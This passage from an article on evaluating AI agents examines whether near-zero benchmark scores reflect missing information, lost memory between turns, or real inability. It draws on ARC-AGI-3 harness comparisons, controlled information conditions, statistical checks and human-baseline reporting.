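| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.135 | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.035 | 0.285 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.031 | 0.329 |

GPT-5-mini rose from last place to second, so its near-zero score did not mean it couldn't program. Ma and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was missing information rather than the ability to carry out the task.

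That conclusion is a little too strong. The full specification includes the developers' hints and names the files and functions to edit, which an agent would normally have to find by reading the code. Productivity measures how closely the agent's changes match the developers' own, not whether the code passes its tests, so an agent that knows which function to edit may score higher even if its fix is wrong. A third condition, with the full issue but no hints or file and function names, would show how much of the gain came from understanding the request.

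The simulated users may also have contributed to the low scores in the sparse version. A quarter of them answered only multiple-choice questions, and another quarter answered only very simple ones. GPT-5-mini usually tried to find out more, asking at least one question in 80% of its runs.

Supplying information can also rule out a cause. The agents that played Earthborne Rangers for Epoch AI had the rulebook, so missing rules cannot explain why they did so much worse than an expert.

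### Comparing failed runs with one another

When every run fails, the evaluator can still learn something by comparing where the runs ended. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, use this idea to choose which of an agent's decisions to show to an expert. They run a task several times, find points where the agent took different actions in the same situation, and calculate how much the action reveals about the outcome:

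I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty left after learning the action. Their difference is the mutual information, measured in bits.

Suppose the agent fails at the panel eight times. In four runs it clicks M first and ends with M off. In the other four it presses RST first and ends with M on but the feeders off. If the outcome is defined as success or failure, it is the same in every run, so H(O) and the mutual information are both zero. If the outcome is defined as the panel's final state, H(O) is 1 bit and H(O | A) is zero, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

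Liu and colleagues prove in general that when no run succeeds, success carries no information about any decision, because something that never varies cannot depend on anything else. They also prove that the final states still carry information whenever different actions led to different mixtures of them. A method that learns only from success therefore has nothing to learn from on tasks that the agent always fails.

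The measure finds associations, so the action may not have caused the difference in endings. It also doesn't show which of two wrong endings is closer to the goal, and it is biased upwards in small samples. With eight runs, two possible actions and two equally likely endings, it averages 0.12 bits even when the ending has nothing to do with the action. Liu and colleagues therefore use it to rank decisions, not to test whether a particular one matters.

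A near-zero score may come from slips or from a knowledge gap. Another attempt may fix a slip but won't fill a knowledge gap, so repeating the run is an easy way to look for slips. However, eight failures in a row don't prove a knowledge gap, since an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

### Failing to find out and failing to use what is known

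An agent may fail because it never discovers what it needs, or because it discovers it but doesn't use it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, count these failures separately. Their agents explore a partly visible grid to find subtasks that they must complete in a certain order. The subtasks have meaningless names, so an agent can't guess the order from general knowledge.

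At each step, software works out which moves could be useful. A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful cell, or if the agent is going over the same ground too many times. If no known subtask is ready to complete, the agent should explore, so a wasted move is an exploration error. If the final goal is ready, or the whole map is known and some subtask is ready, a wasted move is an exploitation error. When exploring and completing a subtask would both be sensible, a wasted move counts as both errors. On the panel, an agent that kept clicking M without ever trying RST would be making an exploration error. An agent that saw that M now stays on but never touched the feeders would be making an exploitation error.

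Across 13 models, exploration error on a logarithmic scale accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation error for less than 1%. This is partly built into the environment, because an agent cannot complete a subtask it hasn't found. Exploitation errors would presumably matter more in a task where everything is visible from the start.

Exploration errors also have underlying causes. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a running record of the map and the subtasks, its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved by a similar amount. Poor record-keeping apparently caused much of the exploration error. Prompting GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration helped less, raising its success rate to only 80%.

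An evaluator can also measure exploration without setting a task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets agents explore freely and counts how many important places, objects and states they find. The small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them, but only 18.8% after further training on tasks. An evaluator could use this count even if the agent later failed every task.

Two agents can also waste their steps in opposite ways. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of simulated laboratory measurements to find the best of many candidates. The readings were noisy, so a high one could be luck. Three models used most of their measurements to retest candidates, while one relied too much on single readings. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, and on real protein data it helped two of the models choose much better. The list would probably do little for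 a model that retests too rarely.

### Scoring each stage of a task

Another approach is to divide the task into stages and score each one. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, present PlayScriptBench, in which a model writes a program that plays a browser game such as Snake or Tetris. There are four stages:

1. The model plays briefly, and its observations become a written summary of how the game works.
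2. It writes code that turns a screenshot into a list of objects and positions.
3. It writes code that answers useful questions about those objects, such as whether a jump is safe.
4. It writes the strategy, which uses the code from the second and third stages to play.

The strategy normally runs on correct reference code for reading the screen and answering questions, so the normal setup is an oracle condition. Tong and colleagues also ran two models' strategies on the models' own code. The table shows averages over 16 games.

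| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the screen | 0.793 | 0.609 |
| Accuracy in answering questions | 0.576 | 0.334 |
| Strategy score with reference code | 0.255 | 0.600 |
| Strategy score with the model's own code | 0.013 | 0.052 |

The bottom row alone would suggest that both models are hopeless at these games. The other rows show that GPT-5.6 Luna is better at reading the screen, while Qwen 3.6 Plus is much better at strategy when it has correct information. (A strategy score of 1 matches the best of the 13 models tested, so 0.600 doesn't mean 60% of perfect play.)

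Tong and colleagues blame the collapse on errors in reading the screen. That may be right, but the test also replaced the question-answering code. In another test, they kept the correct screen readings and removed the question-answering code, and the strategy scores fell to 0.036 and 0.120. Errors in the replacement question-answering code could therefore explain much of the collapse. Replacing one piece of reference code at a time would show how much each replacement contributed.

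### A diagnostic procedure

The steps below use invented results for the panel, with 20 runs of each version. The original version gives the agent only screenshots, a mouse and a record of its last few steps. The full version adds the manual, a text readout of the exact state, named commands and a complete record of the run.

| Version | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Full | 19 |
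| Full, without the manual | 4 |
| Full, without the exact state | 17 |
| Full, with a mouse instead of named commands | 18 |
| Full, without the complete record | 9 |

1. Confirm that success is possible. Ask someone who doesn't know the solution to do the task through the agent's interface, with the agent's materials. Run a correct solution through the grader. Compare the prompt with the environment, and read a few runs to check that the agent's actions had the effects they should have had.

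2. Calculate the highest success rate that the failures allow. For the original version, this is about 14%. If that is too high for the purpose of the test, run more trials before drawing any conclusion.

3. Measure partial progress and compare the final states. If most runs stop at the same point, start there. If they stop at many different points, the agent probably has several problems.

4. Run the full version. If the task happens in real time, pause it while the model thinks. Leave out step-by-step procedures and explained errors at first, because an agent could use them in place of the manual or the state, and removing either would then seem harmless. If the agent still fails, add the procedure. If it fails even then, suspect the grader, a hidden requirement, or a need that nobody has listed.

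5. Remove one thing at a time from the full version. Here, the manual and the record clearly matter. The losses of one and two successes for the mouse and the exact state are too small to distinguish from chance.

6. Check whether these losses explain the original score. Without the manual, the agent keeps 4/19 of its successes, and the other removals leave 17/19, 18/19 and 9/19. Multiplying these fractions by the full version's 95% predicts a success rate of about 8% for the original. An agent with that rate would fail all 20 runs about 19% of the time, so the zero needs no further explanation. If the prediction were 50%, something else would have to be wrong.

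7. Add only the things that mattered to the original version. With the manual and the record, the same calculation predicts about 80% success. A much lower result would mean that the remaining problems make each other worse. For example, the agent might manage with either screenshots or a mouse but not with both. In that case, supply the exact state and named commands separately, then together.

8. Repeat the comparison on tasks that played no part in the diagnosis. Otherwise, the evaluator may have found only what was wrong with one panel.

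## How ARC-AGI-3 scores changed with the agent's memory

In the invented panel diagnosis, the agent lost about half its successes when the harness kept only the last few steps of its record. A real agent, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar problem on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games that come without stated rules or goals. Neither of its two harnesses explained how to play, but the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, which let it use much more of its earlier thinking.

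### Why forgetting is expensive in these games

Each ARC-AGI-3 environment is a series of levels. On each turn, the game waits for the agent to press one of up to five keys, undo its last move, or select a grid cell. Later levels combine what the agent learned on earlier ones, so an agent that forgets how something worked on level 2 may be stuck on level 5.

Forgetting also costs points on the levels an agent does finish, because the score for each level, S, falls as the agent uses more actions. The ARC Prize Foundation gives later levels more weight. For an environment with five levels, the score is

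E = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) / 15

An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those levels, each level's score falls to a quarter and the agent scores 10%. The official runs also stop an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and note-taking don't. But an agent that no longer remembers what a key does has to use another action to find out.

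The foundation divides the games into 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 semi-private games that it uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private games that it keeps for its competition. It leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because those games are easier and because it has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### What OpenAI found in July 2026

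At the launch in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which drew on 160 replays and reasoning traces, reported lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

OpenAI was puzzled, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its staff read some of the model's runs and described the cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Models of this kind reason at length in private before they reply, and the reply may be very short. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so on the next turn the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them.

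Suppose the model worked out on move 12 that a block slides until it hits a wall, then replied only "up". On move 13 it would see that it had pressed "up", but it would have to work out the rule again. The foundation's prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model could save a discovery by writing it into its reply, but the prompt contains no warning that everything else will disappear.

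The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame of a game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 frames. One level of one public game takes a person about 50 actions, so a model playing at that pace would lose the first frames of the level before finishing it.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning, and instead of deleting old messages, it used compaction, which summarizes the older part of a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. With its earlier conclusions still available, the model didn't need to work the game out again on every turn, so it reasoned less before each move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with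 the official harness.

OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two changes, so the result does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a higher score because it was testing its own model. Still, its explanation fits the design of the games well, and ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind with another OpenAI model.

The July figures are easy to mix up, because they come from two sets of games:

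| Score | Model | Games | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official harness |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official harness |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning retained, old context summarised |
| 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official harness |

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with both the 7.8% and the 30.2%. Neither comparison is sound, because the 38.3% comes from easier games than the other two scores. The switch to easier games explains part of the fivefold rise from 7.8% to 38.3%. The memory settings account for the rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, a little less than threefold. The figures also don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 was better.

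OpenAI also estimated from game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. People rarely finish every level as quickly as the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol's score with its memory restored was much closer to that average than its official score was.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two setups. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form the tester cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

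ARC Prize ran each harness at several levels of reasoning effort. The costs are for a whole run of the benchmark, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

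The scores usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best result, and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses run at medium effort, the gap is almost 60 points.

More reasoning effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Constantin reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its best Standard score. A plausible explanation is that more effort helps a model rebuild its understanding of the game on every turn, which it only has to do if it loses its earlier reasoning. But scores this close to 100% also leave little room for improvement, so more effort might still help on harder games.

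The medium reasoning setting was the most expensive, even though less reasoning per turn usually makes a model cheaper to run. ARC Prize explains that at higher effort the model solved games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. The worst Standard result in the table cost more than twice as much as any result with the adapter.

The adapter also helped on games that the model solved with the Standard harness. Across 167 combinations of game and effort setting that the model solved both with and without the adapter, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were 3.66 times as fast.

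ARC Prize was struck by how GPT-6 Astra turned the games' mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. That shorthand is useful only if the model still has it on the next turn. With the Standard harness, the score therefore depends partly on whether a model recognises what it will need later and writes it down. Some people may want to measure this ability, but it is different from working out the rules.

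ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The 96% figure must refer to the adapter runs, because a model that did this with the Standard harness would have scored far above 62.7%.

### The comparison that spread

Many reports of the launch, including coverage in Constantin's own publication, The Next Web, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin notes that the two scores come from different harnesses.

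With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with the older model to 62.7% with the newer one, a gain of about 55 points. Changing the harness added another 37 points. The harness therefore accounts for only part of the improvement, although the headline of Constantin's article comes close to crediting it with all of it.

The gain can't be divided into exactly 55 points from the model and 37 from its memory, because the split would be quite different if ARC Prize had changed the harness first. GPT-5.6 Sol might then have scored about 30% on the semi-private games. A fair split would require scores for all four combinations of model and harness on the same games, but OpenAI's July result for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning is on the public games.

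### The latest results

By November, several models had reached or come close to the maximum score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. Scores with the Standard harness remain much lower and further apart. The Standard harness figures below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December.

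| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon score 31 points apart with the Standard harness and almost the same with the adapter. A buyer whose software preserves reasoning would have little reason to prefer either model based on these scores, but the difference could matter a lot to a buyer whose software keeps only the model's notes.

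The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 is an inference, because ARC Prize's results table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column and doesn't name the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% in that column is its adapter score, so Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72% presumably comes from an adapter too. But the column also includes GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the official harness in July. ARC Prize has promised to report both conditions with clear labels on its leaderboard, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does define them. The results table needs the same labels. Without them, readers can't tell, for example, whether Claude Haiku 5.5 kept or lost its reasoning when it scored 2.82%.

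### NVIDIA's result with Claude Opus 5

NVIDIA reported an even larger gap for Claude Opus 5. The model scored about 30% in ARC Prize's test but 100% inside NVIDIA's own agent system, AVO, where it finished all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. In AVO, it received each frame as an exact text grid, along with a list of the available actions, but no description of the rules or goals.

AVO has a persistent memory of earlier results and reasoning. It also has a supervisor that detects when the agent stagnates or repeats unproductive cycles and can redirect it. NVIDIA first used the system to speed up programs for graphics chips, so it did not build AVO for these games.

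The 100% score is on the 25 public games, while ARC Prize's 30% score is on the semi-private ones. The reasoning settings also differed. NVIDIA warns that the difference between the two scores does not measure what AVO contributed.

A better comparison is VISTA, another harness that finished all 183 public levels with Claude Opus 5. It took 7,542 actions, about 14% more than AVO, and its main version showed the model images instead of text. VISTA ran the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, so AVO's particular memory system cannot have been essential for finishing the games. That memory system may have saved some actions, but the two harnesses differed in too many other ways to be sure.

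NVIDIA's result is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 can get through these 25 games without a manual, but weaker evidence about how it would do on unfamiliar games. The public set had been online for months, so information about it could have reached the model's training data. NVIDIA also borrowed parts of its interface from VISTA, whose developers had worked on the same games. Running AVO on the semi-private set would resolve much of this doubt.

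### The case for each harness

The main argument for a common harness is that it keeps comparisons between models simple. A common harness also addresses the foundation's worry about strategies built into a harness.

Retained reasoning doesn't raise that worry in the same way, because it contains only what the model worked out itself. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this in his July reply to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that he objected to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this tolerable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

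OpenAI argues that the official harness tested its model in a condition that customers have no reason to choose. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its own products. Developers who use the current version of its API, the service through which other software sends requests to a model, can retain that reasoning by passing along the previous response's identifier. If users can remove a handicap that easily, a score obtained under it is weak evidence of what the model can do for them.

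Human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and the foundation uses their action counts as the baseline. A harness that deletes the agent's reasoning after every move therefore gives the agent a different task from the one the people did.

A common harness is not necessarily neutral either. A harness that keeps only written notes favours models that write good ones. The Decoder also reported a question about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older kind of API that lacked features already available for Claude. If so, the models had unequal access to information from earlier in their runs, even though the procedure was nominally the same.

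The adapter also has weaknesses. The tester cannot inspect the reasoning it preserves, and the developer controls how it summarises a long history. A high score could therefore be partly due to an excellent summariser, which customers using the model through other software would not get. The foundation expected the distinction between harness and model to become less clear, and predicted in its March report that the best general ideas from harness research would eventually move behind the API and become part of the models that developers sell.

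The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, because a model that discovers a rule has still done so even if the discovery is later deleted. The Standard score measures something narrower, which is how well a model performs when it can keep only its own notes. It also separates the leading models better at present, but only because most of them score near the maximum with an adapter.

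### Lost reasoning can look like missing rules

Neither harness gave GPT-6 Astra the rules or goals, so a lack of instructions cannot explain why it scored 37 points lower with one of them. It could evidently learn what it needed by playing. The extra information in the adapter condition came from the model's own earlier work.

Instructions might still have helped a lot with the Standard harness, because a manual in the prompt is there on every turn and the agent doesn't need to remember the rules. If an evaluator added a manual and the score rose from 62.7% to 95%, they would probably conclude that the model had been unable to discover the rules, when it might have discovered them many times and lost them after each move.

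An evaluator could make the same mistake with the panel. Suppose an agent presses RST, sees that M now stays on, and concludes that RST released a lock. If the harness keeps the action but drops the conclusion, the agent may be confused the next time M trips. Either providing the manual or letting the agent keep its reasoning would solve this problem. To tell which one the agent lacked, the evaluator has to run the test with retained reasoning and no manual. If the agent then succeeds, it didn't need the manual to work out the rules.

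## Running and reporting several information conditions

Many of the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons failed because two things changed at once, either the model and the harness or the harness and the set of games. An evaluator who wants to know what a manual or a memory is worth has to plan the comparison before the first run:

1. Fix the tasks, the grader, the harness and the limits on steps, tokens and time.
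2. Write versions of the test that differ in one kind of information.
3. Run every model on every task in every version, several times each.
4. Compare each task with itself across versions before averaging anything.

### One set of tasks, two ways of giving the information

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, did the first, second and fourth of these carefully but did not do the repeats. They ran 15 models with downloadable weights on 24 invented tasks, such as matching invoices to orders or repairing a small program. In one version, the agent has the final information from the start. In the other, one piece of information is out of date, and the agent receives an explicit correction when it first uses that information.

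In one task, the agent books a conference trip. The second version gives a start date one day too late. When the agent first searches for a train or hotel, the result includes a notice with the right date, and from then on the agent has the same information as in the first version. The grader applies the same criteria to both versions. For every task, the team also wrote a scripted solution that ignores the correction and confirmed that it fails. If it had passed, an agent could also have passed the second version without noticing the correction.

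The correction usually arrives before the agent has committed to anything, except in the three software tasks, where it arrives after the agent has started editing. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether an agent uses new information, and provides little evidence about whether it can undo a booking.

It is hard to keep the harness fixed, even when its code stays the same. The runner could not start if anyone had altered its code, but five of the models ran on rented machines that did not all have the same version of a graphics driver. Eleven runs were accidentally done twice. The three pairs from the same machine matched token for token. The eight pairs run on different driver versions all differed, and in five of them the score changed or the correction reached the agent in only one of the runs. It is safest to run both versions of a task on the same machine.

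In 31 of the 360 runs with a correction, the agent never got far enough to receive it. Zhu and colleagues were right to count these runs, because dropping them would have removed runs that stalled early from the version with the correction but not from the other.

### Counting the tasks that changed

Fifteen models and 24 tasks give 360 pairs of runs:

| | Success after a correction | Failure after a correction |
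|---|---|---|
| Success with final information | 77 | 52 |
| Failure with final information | 20 | 211 |

The success rate fell from 35.8% to 26.9%. McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether such a fall could be chance. It ignores the 288 pairs that came out the same both times. If the correction made no difference, each of the other 72 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the statistic is

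χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 20)² / (52 + 20) ≈ 14.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of experiments, and one as high as 14.2 in about one experiment in 6,000.

That figure greatly overstates the certainty of the result, because the test assumes 360 independent pairs. The pairs come from only 24 tasks, each attempted by the same 15 models, which include four versions of Gemma and three of Qwen. A badly worded correction in one task might mislead all seven of these models, and the test would count their results as seven independent pieces of evidence. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues did not run a significance test.

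Three tasks account for 19 of the 52 losses and none of the gains. Removing them lowers the statistic to 3.2, which is no longer significant. Removing the software tasks instead, which had seven gains and one loss, raises it to 22.6. Neither figure should be the reported result, because both come from choosing tasks after seeing the scores, but they show how much the statistic depends on a few tasks.

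A better method is to resample whole tasks. The evaluator draws 24 tasks at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, keeps every model's runs on each task drawn, and recalculates the average change. They repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval, which will be wide if the effect comes mostly from a few tasks. Another option is a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in task difficulty and model strength.

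The lack of repeated runs causes a separate problem. An agent that solves a task half the time will get a different result in half of all pairs of identical runs. These chance differences go equally in both directions on average, so they are unlikely to explain 52 against 20. But some of the 52 failures may be due to chance, so the net loss of 32, or 8.9 percentage points, is a better estimate of the correction's effect. With several runs per version, the evaluator can average the results for each task and compare the averages. Extra runs reduce the chance variation within each task, but the comparison still covers only 24 tasks.

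Comparisons must also use the same tasks on both sides. In a third condition, an operation such as a booking returns "submitted" without confirming that it worked. This condition makes sense for only 12 of the tasks, so the right baseline is the 70 successes in 180 runs on those 12. Zhu and colleagues ran each task once with an operation that had worked and once with one that hadn't. Agents succeeded in 67 of 180 runs when the operation had worked and 14 of 180 when it hadn't. The combined rate of 22.5% would have hidden that nearly all of the drop in success came from runs where the operation had failed.

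### Whether the information changes the ranking

Extra information can help every model equally, or it can change which one looks best, as the clue booklets did in TextQuests and the written procedures did in ASI-Bench. Suppose three models attempt 20 panel tasks with and without the manual:

| Model | Goal only | Goal and manual | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 15 | 9 |

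For A and B, the manual only makes the test easier, so someone choosing between them could use either column. The choice between A and C depends on whether the manual will be available, so a single ranking would mislead some readers.

With the manual, C gained five more tasks than A, or 25 percentage points, and this difference is the number to check. Suppose A solved five new tasks with the manual and lost one, and C solved ten and lost one. If the two models' gains are independent, the 95% interval around the 25-point difference is about plus or minus 34 points, so the reversal could easily be chance. With 200 tasks and the same rates, the interval would be plus or minus 11 points. A test may have enough tasks to show that a manual helps, but far too few to show that it helps one model more than another.

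Gains can also differ because models start from different scores. A model that already solves 19 of 20 tasks can gain only one, and the three AGIBenchmark models that solved no tasks with the final information could not lose any. In that experiment, the correction lowered most scores but changed the order of only three of the 105 pairs of models, and the gaps in those pairs were never more than three tasks.

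### Separating content from length

Adding a manual also makes the prompt longer. A longer prompt might distract the agent or crowd out its record of earlier steps, or any official-looking text might make it more careful. To measure the effect of the manual's content, the evaluator also needs a condition that replaces the manual with equally long text that doesn't help with the task.

*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several such controls with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 2,133 text-based household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark. The full instructions have one paragraph of advice for the particular kind of task and one of general advice. The table gives the average success rate over three runs of the whole set.

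| Text added to the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Neutral symbols, as long as the full instructions | 41.4% |
| General advice | 49.2% |
| General advice, plus advice for another kind of task | 48.3% |
| Advice for the right kind of task | 62.0% |
| General advice, plus advice for the right kind of task | 65.7% |

The symbols made no difference to success, so the 24-point gain from the full instructions must come from their content. The version with mismatched advice scores 6.6 points higher than no text at all, but this doesn't show that wrong instructions help, because that version also includes the general advice, which scores 49.2% alone. Adding the mismatched advice to the general advice gained nothing, while adding the right advice gained 16.5 points.

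Jiang and colleagues also accounted for related tasks by resampling whole floor plans, since many of the tasks share one of 108 floor plans. In the first of the three runs, agents scored 25.1 points higher with the full instructions than with the symbols, with an interval from 20.3 to 29.4. Agents used about a quarter more tokens with the symbols than with no added text, which could have lowered the score if the limit had been on tokens instead of steps.

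A model may find meaningless symbols easier to ignore than sensible but irrelevant text. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) therefore used irrelevant text of this kind as a comparison. Nine model configurations answered each of 56 data-science tasks three times, in a single reply each time. The prompt included no guide, a guide that another model had written for that kind of work, or a guide of almost exactly the same length to setting up office supplies. The pass rate was 68.3% with no guide, 67.5% with the data-science guide and 66.9% with the office-supply guide. The 0.6-point difference between the two guides is well within chance.

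For the panel, a suitable control would be a coffee machine manual with the same layout and number of tokens. Huang cautions that irrelevant instructions can still change what a model does, so running the version with no added text is also worthwhile.

### What human testers were given

A human score depends on the information condition too. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 153 people and 960 questions about images. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question were right 66.9% of the time. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81.0% of the time. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second, so a developer could truthfully describe seven of the models as either better or worse than people, depending on the comparison group.

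Readers can seldom tell which kind of comparison they are reading. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports on benchmarks of this type and found that 52 had no human score, only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

The usual advice is to test people and models under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing the two, recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI system. It also proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

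Human testers can't be matched to an agent in every respect, since nobody can delete a person's reasoning between moves. If the harness keeps a complete record of the run, human testers should at least have paper for notes, since few people can remember 60 actions exactly. A person who has attempted a task with a manual also can't fairly attempt it again without one. Kang and colleagues rotated the assignments so that every question appeared in every condition across the group.

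Testers' prior knowledge matters as much as the information they are given. An electrician facing the panel without a manual knows to start with the main breaker, but an office worker probably doesn't. It is reasonable to test either one, but the results measure different things. For example, VideoGameBench's developers played the games themselves, which helped them check the interface but didn't measure how a newcomer would do.

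The tools people are given can change what a human score means. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task with about four hours, access to the same simulated business user as the agent, and help from Claude Opus 4.8. The agent did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks. This result compares the agent with a person assisted by AI, and the better of two people is a higher standard than a typical person.

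Choosing which people to count in the human baseline has a similar effect. The ARC Prize Foundation bases each level's baseline on the median result among the people who completed it. People who got stuck therefore don't affect the baseline, but an agent that gets stuck scores zero for the level.

Some benchmarks take their human scores from older studies. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on psychology experiments, does this for nearly all its baselines and lists how its versions differ from the originals. For example, the pictures in its recognition task are probably easier than the source study's photographs, so agents look better against that baseline than they should.

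*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, covers most of this. A report that meets the standard gives the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. If there is no human baseline, the report explains why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found that many of the recommended details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

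### What a report must disclose

- The claim that the score is meant to support.
- The full text of every prompt, manual, hint and procedure, and which conditions included it.
- What the agent saw at each step, which actions it had, and what it learned after an error.
- What the harness kept from earlier steps, including the model's own reasoning.
- The exact model, reasoning setting, harness version and serving software.
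- The limits on actions, tokens, time and cost, and how many runs reached them.
- What the grader checked, and where the agent could have learned of each requirement.
- The number of tasks, how they are related, and the number of runs per task and condition.
- For each model, how many tasks improved, got worse or stayed the same between conditions, with an interval that allows for related tasks.
- Runs that the evaluator excluded or repeated, and why.
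- Whether the tasks or manuals were public before the model's training ended.
- For human testers, who they were, what they knew, what they could consult, whether they could take notes, and which of them counted towards the score.

### A sample report

The results below are invented.

> This experiment tested whether a manual helps agents restart unfamiliar control panels, and whether it helps one model more than the other. Models A and B each attempted 60 tasks on 12 unpublished panel designs, five times per condition. Every run used the same harness, screenshots, mouse, full record of earlier steps and limit of 60 actions. The only feedback was the next screenshot. The grader checked that every circuit was live, and the prompt stated this requirement. The appendix contains all prompts, both manuals, software versions and run records. No runs were excluded.

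| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 35% | 41% |
| Goal and a coffee-machine manual of equal length | 34% | 40% |
| Goal and the panel's manual | 58% | 52% |

> Compared with giving the goal alone, adding the panel's manual raised A's success rate by 23 points (95% interval 14 to 32) and B's by 11 (4 to 18). A improved on 24 tasks and got worse on 5, while B improved on 15 and got worse on 6. A gained 12 points more than B (1 to 23). The intervals come from resampling whole panel designs. The irrelevant manual had no measurable effect. The content of the panel's manual helped both models, and probably helped A more. The models differed by 6 points in each condition, which is too small a gap to show which is better. Twenty-four electricians who had never seen these panels also attempted five tasks each through the same interface, with paper for notes. The 12 who had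 the manual succeeded in 80% of attempts, and the 12 who did not succeeded in 62%. All 24 already knew the usual order for closing breakers, so their scores do not show how well people without electrical training would do.
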